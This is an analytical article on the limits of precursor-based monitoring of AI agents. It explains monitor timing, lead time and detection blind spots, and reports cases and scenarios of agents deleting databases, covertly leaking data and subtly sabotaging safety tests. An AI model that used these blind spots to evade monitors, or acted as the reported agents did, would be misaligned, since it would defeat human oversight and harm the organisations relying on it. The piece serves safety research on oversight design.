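# Limits of monitoring for warning signs when an AI agent's harmful action needs little preparation

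## What monitoring for warning signs is and what it assumes

Monitoring for warning signs means overseeing AI systems by looking for evidence that a harmful action is coming. Intelligence services developed the method to foresee military attacks, and AI safety researchers have borrowed it.

Suppose a software company uses an AI system to maintain its customer database. The system can read and change records, run code and open network connections without anyone approving each step. A second program, the monitor, reads a log of everything the system does. When the log shows repeated searches for an administrator's password that the task does not require, the monitor raises an alert. An engineer suspends the system, and the company works out what was going on before it loses any records.

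The system in this example is an AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools (files, accounts, code, networks) with little or no human approval of each step. The password search is a precursor, or warning sign, an observable event that tends to come before a harmful act but is not itself the harm. Precursor-based monitoring means looking for precursors and intervening when one is found.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitoring covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agents. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, which roughly means persistently and covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

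Besides looking for earlier signs, a monitor can check the harmful action itself when the agent proposes it. For example, the company could hold every command that deletes records until a person or a second model approves it. A monitor can also look for damage, such as a table that has shrunk overnight, so that someone can restore a backup. People call all of this monitoring, but only the search for earlier signs requires the agent to have done something odd beforehand. OpenAI's system reads sessions after the agent has acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, faster processing could eventually allow checks before an action goes through.

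### Indications and warning

Intelligence analysts call their version of the method "indications and warning". The classic account is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened edition of a classified textbook from the early 1970s. Grabo was a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and worked mostly on warning of attack.

Analysts begin by listing the steps that an adversary should or may take in preparing for war. Grabo calls each of these steps an indicator, and evidence that the adversary is taking one of them an indication. If the list includes a call-up of reservists, for example, a report that one district called up its reservists on Tuesday is an indication. Analysts derive the list from logic and long precedent, what they know of the country's military doctrine, and its conduct in recent wars or crises. Logic alone is enough for the core items, because no army can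 attack without supplying its troops, moving or at least alerting them, and giving the order.

The lists became long. *Study in Indications Methodology*, a paper from the CIA's archive, describes one with 123 types of action that a Soviet or Chinese bloc country might take if it meant to go to war. One type was active reconnaissance, which analysts counted as observed when a Soviet aircraft flew over a US carrier. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* (1959) describes narrower lists for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which could support a suspicion of civil defence preparations.

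Patton defines an indicator as a major action that the enemy *must* take before it is ready to fight, while Grabo defines it as a step that the enemy should or may take. Analysts who have not seen a step have some reason to relax if it is unavoidable and hard to hide, but less if it is merely likely. Grabo's experience supports the weaker wording. She writes that even a crisis that ends in a large mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full indicator list, and that even the best collection system will observe a smaller fraction still.

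### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. By loss of control they mean a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse outcomes they did not want. They drew mainly on four closed discussions in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, and added interviews and two crisis simulations. They propose seven indicators:

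- scheming: covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to follow the intended ones;
- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings;
- deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission;
- self-preserving behaviour: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator granted;
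- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training and is wrong in a new situation;
- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates.

The list is looser than a list of war preparations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define an indicator as a behaviour that *could* signal progress towards loss of control, and drift and goal misgeneralisation are more like faults in a system than steps it takes towards an end. No item on the list is a step an agent must take before it can cause harm.

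Whether an event counts as a precursor also depends on which harm the observer has in mind. One of the indications that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected is a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database. The deletion was the harm itself for the company, but a warning for someone worried about a much larger loss of control over AI.

Their scale of warning levels adds these observations up.

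| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
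| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classified a group of recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models as Level 2. Agents had acted against real systems without anyone's specific authorisation, and every case involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

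A level like this describes the state of AI systems in general. Grabo separates strategic warning, which can come weeks or months ahead, from tactical warning, which reaches a commander when the attacking forces are already moving. The scale offers something like strategic warning. The company with the customer database wants to know whether its own agent will delete the records this afternoon, which it can't learn from Level 2.

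The framework also relies on a claim about how quickly loss of control develops. In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that it is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously", but later they more cautiously report their working group's view that it *may* emerge gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the work makes the strongest claim, that loss of control "happens incrementally". In its account, a model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time.

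This view rests on expert judgement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, and they mention a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the breakdown is sudden. Even if they are right about the general course of events, that tells us little about a single act. An agent could wipe a database in a few seconds even if people had taken years to hand over influence to AI systems across the economy.

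### Why the approach appeals

Warning is attractive because it lets people choose between several responses instead of only reacting. Patton feared that as missiles shortened the time between a decision to attack and the attack, intelligence would have to leave the problem to military operations, reducing the nation's flexibility. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) started from a similar complaint among NATO agencies and governments, that their defence against cyber incidents mostly began after the damage. They proposed indications and warning as a remedy.

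Police want early signs for the same reason, since they would rather stop a violent attack than investigate one. The AI warning scale was modeled partly on the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, which help security staff decide how much protection to put in place.

Monitoring also has practical advantages for AI developers. Agents are useful largely because nobody has to approve each step, and a monitor that intervenes only when it detects something suspicious lets most of their work continue uninterrupted. Developers also don't have to determine what a model "really wants", which nobody can yet do with confidence. And there seem to be plenty of warning signs to look for. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception among those that researchers have already identified in advanced models.

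### Four assumptions

Precursor-based monitoring prevents harm only if four things are true:

1. The harm needs preparation.
2. The preparation leaves readable signs.
3. Someone reads the signs correctly.
4. Enough time remains to act.

Invading armies usually meet the first condition, though some prepare for much longer than others. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. The Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare before it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. Patton saw a harder case in places where tension was chronic and the forces for a limited attack were already in position. Only the political decision was missing, and he wrote that the search for patterns of preparation could not go a great deal further there. An AI agent that already holds every permission it needs is much like those forces.

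Preparation can also happen out of sight. Grabo thought that major troop movements could almost never be hidden completely, but that the last steps often could, because staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final orders involve little visible activity. For AI, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked what outsiders could detect from public information. They identified 12 kinds of observable trace from the literature and 14 expert interviews, including conversations that users publish and unexpected network connections. They judged such monitoring worth building, but concluded that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most telling traces are in private records, such as the internal logs of AI providers, and outsiders see even less when an agent runs on its owner's own machines.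 A company that reads its own agent's logs is better placed, but it still sees only what the agent did and wrote.

Then someone has to interpret the signs. Grabo writes that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning", and her cases support this. For at least a year before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, US intelligence received about one report a month that named a date for the attack. Analysts gave the one for June no more weight than the earlier ones, and Grabo does not think they had reason to give it more, because the sources were doubtful. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* treats any judgment that a warning is ambiguous or unambiguous as subjective.

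The same problem has already appeared with AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) says that earlier research hasn't settled which combination of behaviours shows that a system is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are isolated failures in a particular test. It proposes 13 measurable aspects to fill this gap.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale also leaves room for dispute. Its analysts found three of the seven indicators together in one of the incidents it placed at Level 2, which came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. Level 2 is defensible because the other Level 4 criteria include widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the UK institute reported no evidence of harm. But the criteria are joined by "and/or", so another careful reader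 could have chosen a higher level.

Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

The last condition is time to act, though having time doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. US and allied forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. By 15 November an intelligence committee in Washington had given what Grabo considers a substantial warning of major intervention. When the great Chinese offensive began on 26 November, nobody had ordered the allied advance to halt or prepared defences. Grabo's rule is therefore that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker, and that its purpose is action.

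Grabo also argues that evidence does not necessarily improve as an attack approaches, contrary to common belief. The signs often become fewer in the final days because the large, visible preparations are complete, so anyone who waits for certainty may wait too long. With AI agents, this interval can be far shorter than in the cases she dealt with. None of the incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in August 2026 had real-time monitoring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems operate faster than people can respond, and that at critical levels of risk the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

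## Which harmful actions need little preparation

A low-preparation action is a harmful act that an agent can carry out with few or no observable earlier steps, given the access it already has. The definition depends on how much preparation the act requires. An agent may prepare more than it has to, for instance by rehearsing, and a monitor may notice, but nobody can rely on that.

People can take such actions too. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency misunderstood a drill and sent a statewide warning of a ballistic missile attack. The warning went out automatically to phones, radio and television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the employee believed the threat was real and that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites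 human error*. Hara (2018) told the state in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

### Cheap, fast and unilateral

The false alert took few resources or skills beyond those the employee already had. It was also fast, with little time between the decision and the effect, and unilateral, since nobody else had to help or approve. An action can have any one of these properties without the other two.

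An action that needs few resources can still be slow and depend on other people. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* describes a hypothetical AI model that works inside the US government and tries to pass secrets to China. The model needs no money or special equipment, but it has to get one employee to share classified information and another to approve the message passing it on, and either of them could become suspicious.

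When criminals break into a company network, often one group gets in and a second group takes over to do the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This speed depends on specialised software and on cooperation between criminals, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools while breaking in.

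A harmful action carried out by one person can still take a lot of time and money. Someone building a bomb alone might spend a year and all their savings buying materials and learning skills, which gives a shopkeeper or neighbour a year to notice.

An action with all three properties gives a monitor the fewest warning signs to detect. Each property is a matter of degree, and an organisation can often change it. For example, the FCC told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the Hawaii alert, because the sender was the only person who thought the missile was real.

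### Preparation depends on access

An outsider who wanted to delete the customer database that the software company's agent maintains would have to find a way into the network, obtain an administrator's credentials and locate the records. That could take weeks, and every step might set off an alarm. The agent needs none of this preparation because an engineer has already given it permission to delete records, so it can do the same damage with one command.

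Outsiders can also act quickly once they get in. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders in 2025 was 29 minutes. Breakout time is roughly how long intruders take to spread beyond the first computer they enter.

Security specialists call a person who starts with legitimate access an insider. The *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential for someone with authorised access to harm an organisation, whether maliciously or unintentionally. An earlier edition, CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006), noted that companies install firewalls and electronic door locks mainly against outsiders. According to the *Advisory Memorandum on the Insider Threat to U.S. Government Information Systems* (1999), a US government commission found in 1994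 that people with security clearance and authorised access were behind the great majority of past compromises.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that AI models now belong in the category of insider risks. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its staff can build agents that handle its most sensitive unclassified data.

Ordinary office agents also have consequential powers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people set limits on agents, used four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. An assistant that handles someone's email and invoices may need all four to do its job.

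The same act can be a long project for one agent and a single step for another. It can also become a single step as soon as somebody adds a permission. A monitor that reads only the agent's log will miss this change, because a person made it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. For example, staff might reuse credentials from a live system in a test environment, or grant broad access because a security problem seems urgent. The paper reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and points out that a model with too much access may not need to evade anyone.

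### Irreversibility, severity, intent and secrecy

How much preparation an action needs is separate from whether it can be undone, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent can rename a thousand files in a second without preparation, and it can reverse the change if it kept a list of the original names. Demolishing a building takes months of planning, and nobody can undo it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A leak can't meet the last condition, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The paper sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and puts 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. These labels are drafts,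 and when one of the two authors, working with an AI system, rated 148 of the tools again, the new rating matched the label for only 75. Where the ratings differed, the new one was usually a higher class.

Severity also varies independently of preparation. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades single agent actions by whether they are reversible, how far their effects reach and whether they involve special privileges. Deleting a file is level 3, creating a calendar event that includes an outsider can be level 4 even though it is reversible, and sharing a file is level 5. Each action takes the agent one command.

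The definition also doesn't require intent to harm or secrecy. The employee in Hawaii meant to protect people, and sent the message openly to the entire state. An agent has to conceal a low-preparation action only until it takes effect, which may be immediately, while a spy may have to stay hidden for months.

### Thinking about harm and preparing for it

Outward preparation, such as copying a file, opening an account or asking for a password, changes something that others could observe. However, a person can deliberate about an act for years without leaving a trace.

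Unlike people, many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that it intends to wipe a database, and a monitor reads this in time, the statement is a warning sign even though the agent has done nothing yet. But the agent could also wipe the database without writing this first.

An agent that causes harm by mistake may have no harmful intention for a monitor to find. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studied agents that caused harm after receiving harmless, realistic requests. The researchers read each agent's reasoning to see whether it had adopted the harm as a goal or made a mistake while pursuing a harmless one. A monitor that read the reasoning before such a mistake would probably have found an ordinary plan for the task. AI agents have deleted live databases through mistakes of this kind.

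### Hard cases

A harmful action that someone has deliberated over for a long time can still take only a single act to carry out. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The plane crashed, killing all 150 people on board. Changing the altitude setting took one second, according to AIN's *Germanwings Copilot Rehearsed Crash Settings* (2015).

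Lubitz had practised on the outbound flight the same day. Alone in the cockpit, he set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet five times in about four minutes and restored it before the captain came back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germanwings crash copilot tried descent on earlier flight, report says* (2015). The plane was already descending on autopilot, so the settings did not affect its path, according to the French investigators' *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (BEA, 2016). Investigators found the settings on the flight recorder after the crash.

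The crash fits the definition even though Lubitz planned it. He didn't need the rehearsal. He only had to wait for the captain to leave him alone in the cockpit, which made it possible to act unilaterally.

A large harm can also come from many small, unremarkable acts. The DeepMind reviewers imagine a model that helps write the company's safety software and has goals its developers did not intend. It adds small weaknesses that make testing or monitoring a few percentage points worse. Months or years later, a more capable model passes the weakened tests and causes severe harm. Each edit needs little preparation, but the final harm needs a lot because it depends on the earlier edits. Those edits are observable, so people would have months to find the pattern, provided they could tell sabotage from ordinary bugs.

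Other preparation looks like normal work. North Korean IT workers, for example, use false identities to get hired by foreign companies. Kutscher reports that the median time to detect such workers was 122 days, the same as for espionage, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. An AI agent could likewise learn about its surroundings through its assigned tasks. Two routine steps, such as reading a confidential file and sending an email, may together amount to a leak. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, notes that some actions are harmful individually and others only in combination.

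A harmful action still counts as needing preparation if the preparation was disguised, because the steps took place and somebody could have recorded them. A more perceptive monitor might have recognised those steps, but it couldn't detect steps that never happened.

An accident counts if the person or system that caused it needed few earlier steps, as with the false alert in Hawaii. Another example is the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more. The company had done a great deal of work to be able to update so many machines, but none of it was preparation for harm.

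### Does catastrophic harm always need long preparation?

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still argue that a true catastrophe would give plenty of warning. The argument has five steps:

1. A catastrophe requires control over large physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
2. Organisations won't give an AI system that control until it has proved reliable in less important work.
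3. An AI system bent on catastrophe would therefore have to gather control, resources and human helpers for itself, which would take a long time.
4. It would have to hide a great many actions during that time, and some of them would show.
5. People watching for signs would therefore have a chance to stop it.

The best support for the first, third and fourth steps comes from *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer. He and two colleagues worked out how an AI system might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that the AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going without human support. Vermeer writes that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

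The second step comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

Vermeer's team considered only human extinction and excluded global catastrophe and the collapse of society as too small. The DeepMind reviewers assumed a much lower threshold for severe harm: more than $1 billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike update exceeded the figure for economic damage, and the Germanwings crash exceeded the figure for deaths. Neither was a catastrophe for humanity, but they show that an act can cause severe harm without a long campaign behind it.

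The step about proven reliability is plausible, but it undermines the next one, because if an organisation hands over more control as a system proves itself, the system has less power left to gather. *AI as Normal Technology* treats the possibility that a system behaves well only until it has enough power as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and during use, and it expects people to keep control of important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues are less reassured, because governments are already giving models privileged access while misalignment remains an unsolved scientific problem.

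*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* multiplies separate scores for a system's motives, its capabilities and the weakness of the controls on it. The result is high only when all three scores are high, so loss of control requires several things to go wrong together. But the formula sets no minimum time for this to happen. An agent could have the capability and the access for a year, then acquire the motive in the middle of a task.

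Some harms require an AI system to take many actions and hide them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system that judges whether a chatbot's answers are safe. To help concentrate economic or political power in a few hands, the system would have to mislead people persistently. The paper illustrates the scale with 100 users who each have 100 safety-critical exchanges, which makes 10,000 judgements. The system would have to distort many of them in a coordinated way.

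People also need to notice a harmful action before the harm becomes unavoidable. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI system which had already taken control would be in no hurry, so most of the work of causing extinction could come afterwards. This assumes that the system has gained control, which might itself need long preparation. Still, people may have only a short time to prevent a harm that takes years to complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that once effects have spread into other systems, stopping their source may not undo the earlier consequences.

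Greater harm usually takes more preparation if we count everyone's work. Engineers spent years building airliners, alert networks and the systems that distribute software updates, but a person or program may need only one command to misuse them.

The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest where the means of harm don't exist yet. In Vermeer's climate scenario, an AI system would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring. Building any other weapon capable of mass killing would also take many steps. Harms that depend on staying hidden for months, as human spies have done, would too. Both kinds of catastrophe remain hypothetical for an AI agent acting on its own initiative.

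The argument for monitoring for warning signs is weaker when the agent already has what it needs to cause harm. An agent that holds a secret can leak it in one message. Human insiders have leaked many secrets, and Pistillo and colleagues list tests in which AI models tried to report information covertly. They caution that models may not behave in deployment as they do in adversarial tests. A catastrophic leak by an AI agent acting alone is still hypothetical.

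Destroying irreplaceable data can also be quick if the agent controls every copy. AI agents have deleted data, but this hurt particular companies and users, not society as a whole. People have also misused controls they already held, as the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz did when he crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. An AI agent causing comparable loss of life this way is hypothetical.

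*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak support for most of the components that loss of control would require. It does not conclude that the risk is low, and warns that safeguards may fall behind what AI systems can do if people underestimate the risk.

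## How much time a monitor needs between the first sign and the harm

A warning sign helps prevent harm only if it appears early enough for someone to act on it. Lead time runs from the first readable warning sign to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. Response time runs from an alert to an effective intervention.

Suppose the software company's agent starts searching for an administrator's password at noon and deletes the customer database at three o'clock, a lead time of three hours. If an engineer needs an hour to notice an alert, work out what it means and suspend the agent, the monitor must raise the alert by two o'clock to save the records.

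### The timing condition

If the lead time is L and the response time is R, an alert is useful only in the first L − R of the lead time, which here is the two hours from noon to two o'clock. If R is longer than L, no alert can prevent the harm, however accurate the monitor is.

A monitor may check at intervals instead of watching continuously, for instance because reading every log costs too much. Let T be the time between checks, and suppose that the sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between one check and the next. If the useful period is no longer than T, the chance that a check falls within it is (L − R)/T. The monitor also has to recognise the sign. If each check does so with probability s, its sensitivity, the chance of a timely alert is

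s × min(1, max(0, L − R)/T).

The "max" turns a negative useful period into zero, and the "min" stops the fraction from exceeding one.

With one check a day and a sensitivity of 0.5, the software company's chance of catching the sign before the harm is 0.5 × 2/24, or about 4%. Raising the sensitivity to 1 would only double this to about 8%. Running the original monitor every two hours would raise it to 50%.

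When the useful period is longer than T, the monitor can check several times. If it makes k checks in that period and each independently succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k, because the probability that they all fail is (1 − s)^k.

If a harm has a lead time of five days and the response time is one hour, the useful period is 119 hours. With daily checks, five fall within that period, or four if the sign appears in the first hour after a check. If each check has a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of a timely alert is 97% with five checks and 94% with four.

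Now suppose the response time is one minute and the lead time is ten seconds, close to the nine seconds one AI agent took to delete a company's database. Even if the monitor raises the alert the moment the sign appears, the engineer suspends the agent 50 seconds after the damage is complete. The chance of a timely alert is therefore zero, even with continuous watching.

The figure for the slow case is probably too high, because the checks may not be independent. A monitor that doesn't recognise a suspicious search on Monday may well overlook the same search on Tuesday. In the extreme case, where every check uses the same evidence and makes the same mistake, five checks detect no more than one, and the chance of detection falls to 50%. Repeated checks help most when the agent leaves new evidence each day or when different monitors do the checking.

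An organisation can check more often, train a better monitor or respond faster without changing the lead time, which depends on the harmful act and the agent's access. Delays and approvals can lengthen it. Automation can make the response much faster. If software suspends the agent within a second of an alert, a lead time of ten seconds leaves at least nine seconds to detect the sign and raise the alert.

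If a monitor stops an agent automatically, no person looks at the alert first, so each false alarm stops legitimate work. More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly raises an alert in 1% of its checks, reading the logs of 1,000 well-behaved agents once a day will produce ten false alarms a day, and reading them hourly will produce 240.

### Hidden defects in machines

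Maintenance engineers face the same problem with machines. They use the term "delay time" for the time between when a hidden defect appears and when it causes a failure. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces delay-time models to work by Christer (1982) and Christer and Waller (1984), and describes them as very common in practice.

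*An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013) describes a simple case in which a machine runs for a random time before damage appears, and then for another random time before it fails. Inspectors check the machine at intervals. It is repaired at the first inspection after damage appears or when it fails, whichever comes first.

The random delay matters because an average lead time can be misleading. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and never overlook a defect. If every defect took exactly 30 days to cause a failure, they would find them all in time (ignoring the time for repairs). Now suppose that the delay only averages 30 days and follows an exponential distribution, so that a damaged machine is as likely to fail tomorrow whether the damage is new or old. With an average delay of m, the share of defects that inspectors find before failure is

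(m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

Perfect inspectors would find 63% of defects in time if the average delay from defect to failure equaled the interval between inspections. More than a third of the machines would fail before the next inspection, because many delays are much shorter than the average. With an average delay of three days, the inspectors would find only 10% of defects in time.

Inspections also tend to find defects that have already been developing for some time. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) models how long a defect in a ship's coating has existed when an inspector arrives, and uses this age as a stand-in for severity. The corresponding quantity for a monitor of AI agents is how much of the lead time has already passed when a check finds the sign.

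### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. For each kind of material, its *Safeguards Glossary* estimates a "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
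| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their oxides and other pure compounds, unused mixed fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency therefore needs to check metal much more often than low-enriched uranium. The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

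These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The agency thus estimates how long the remaining steps would take if it had noticed none of the earlier ones. For the software company's agent, the equivalent estimate would be how long a deletion takes if the agent already has both the permission and a reason to use it.

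The agency also distinguishes protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts until it has a "significant quantity" (such as 8 kg of plutonium), from abrupt diversion, in which it takes that much in a single action. The agency bases the timeliness part of its inspection goal on abrupt diversion.

Matching the inspection interval to the conversion time ensures detection but may not leave enough time to respond. Suppose a state needs seven days to convert its material, and inspectors come every seven days and never miss a diversion. One visit always falls within the seven days of conversion, but it may fall on the last day. If other governments needed three days to intervene, the chance of detecting the diversion in time would be 4/7, or 57%. Conversion time doesn't include transporting the material or assembling the weapon, so governments would actually have somewhat longer to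 respond.

### Slow and fast tumours

Cancer screening shows a further problem, because the cases that periodic checks find are not typical of all cases.

Epidemiologists use "sojourn time" for the period in which a test could find a tumour that hasn't yet caused symptoms. This corresponds to lead time in the timing formula. In medicine, "lead time" means only the time by which screening actually brings the diagnosis forward, as *A note on the catch-up time method* explains.

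Sojourn times for cancer are long compared with anything an agent does. *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes* uses an average of 4.86 years for colorectal cancer. *Evaluation of optimal strategies for breast cancer screening in Ghana* cites an earlier estimate of 2.3 years for breast cancer. In its own model, cancers found between screenings had been present for a median of 3.9 years, but a quarter had been present for less than 1.7 years.

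Screening intervals vary too. *Are international differences in breast cancer survival between Australia and the UK* compares the West Midlands in England, which screened women every three years, with New South Wales in Australia, which screened them every two. If tumours were detectable for an average of 2.3 years before causing symptoms, and these times followed an exponential distribution, a test that never missed a detectable tumour would find 56% of cancers before symptoms on the three-year schedule and 67% on the two-year schedule.

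Screening disproportionately misses dangerous tumours. Screening every three years would be certain to find a slow tumour that is detectable for three years before it causes symptoms, but would have only a one-in-six chance of finding a fast one that is detectable for six months. If both kinds were equally common, screening would find six slow tumours for every fast one.

Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* defines it as sampling in which an observation's chance of inclusion is proportional to one of its characteristics, here the length of the detectable period. Patients whose cancer is found through screening tend to live longer, partly because their tumours were less aggressive to begin with. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* warns that this can make screening look more useful than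 it is.

Frequent checks reduce the bias. *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology* describes a theory that the bias is greatest in the first round of screening and may almost disappear by the third if the interval between rounds is short. The bias seemed to persist in the study's own patients, possibly because the interval was still too long for the fastest-growing tumours.

Some tumours cause symptoms before a mammogram could show them, so no screening interval is short enough to detect them first. *The screening mammography paradox* describes the sojourn time of these tumours as negative. Similarly, when an AI agent's harmful action needs little preparation, the damage may be the first thing anyone could detect.

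The attempts that an AI monitor stops will be a biased sample in the same way. Suppose a company uses the monitor from the worked example, and its agents attempt equal numbers of harmful acts with lead times of five days and of ten seconds. The monitor will stop most of the slow attempts and none of the fast ones. If engineers study only the stopped attempts, they will conclude that harmful acts take days to develop. To estimate lead times properly, they would also have to include the cases they discovered through the damage.

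### Tests that build the preparation in

Several research groups have tested whether AI monitors can raise an alert early enough by giving a monitor the log of an agent's work one step at a time and recording when it intervenes. The results depend heavily on what the researchers put into the logs. If every harmful log contains preparatory steps, the test can measure how well a monitor recognises preparation, but not how often real agents prepare.

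*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,139 such logs, based on cooking, laboratory and digital tasks. Each log had to begin with normal work, continue to a first sign of danger and end with a "trigger", after which the harm would be irreversible. In one example, the agent learns that certain files carry a "critical asset" tag, then skips the confirmation step and deletes them in bulk. The monitor had to interrupt between the first sign and the trigger, and name the specific type of risk.

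The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, did this in 41% of the logs, and the average was 28%. On average, the models stopped the agent too late in 0.4% of logs and too early, before the first sign had appeared, in 47%. All the logs end in harm, so the test has no harmless cases for measuring false alarms. The premature stops are the closest equivalent, because the monitor interrupted the agent when the log showed no danger yet.

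Sun and colleagues suspected that some models were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's premature stops moved into the correct period, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B, a smaller model that had stopped too early almost as often. They conclude that the smaller models depended more on vocabulary and followed the developing danger less well.

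Sun and colleagues required a first sign before every trigger and discarded logs whose sequence of events didn't make sense. This guaranteed the monitor some lead time, so the 0.4% isn't evidence that monitors are rarely too late.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that a log will end in a harmful act when it sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one case, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses which applicants would suit which staff. Each step is defensible, but together they could be preparation for favouring candidates chosen in advance.

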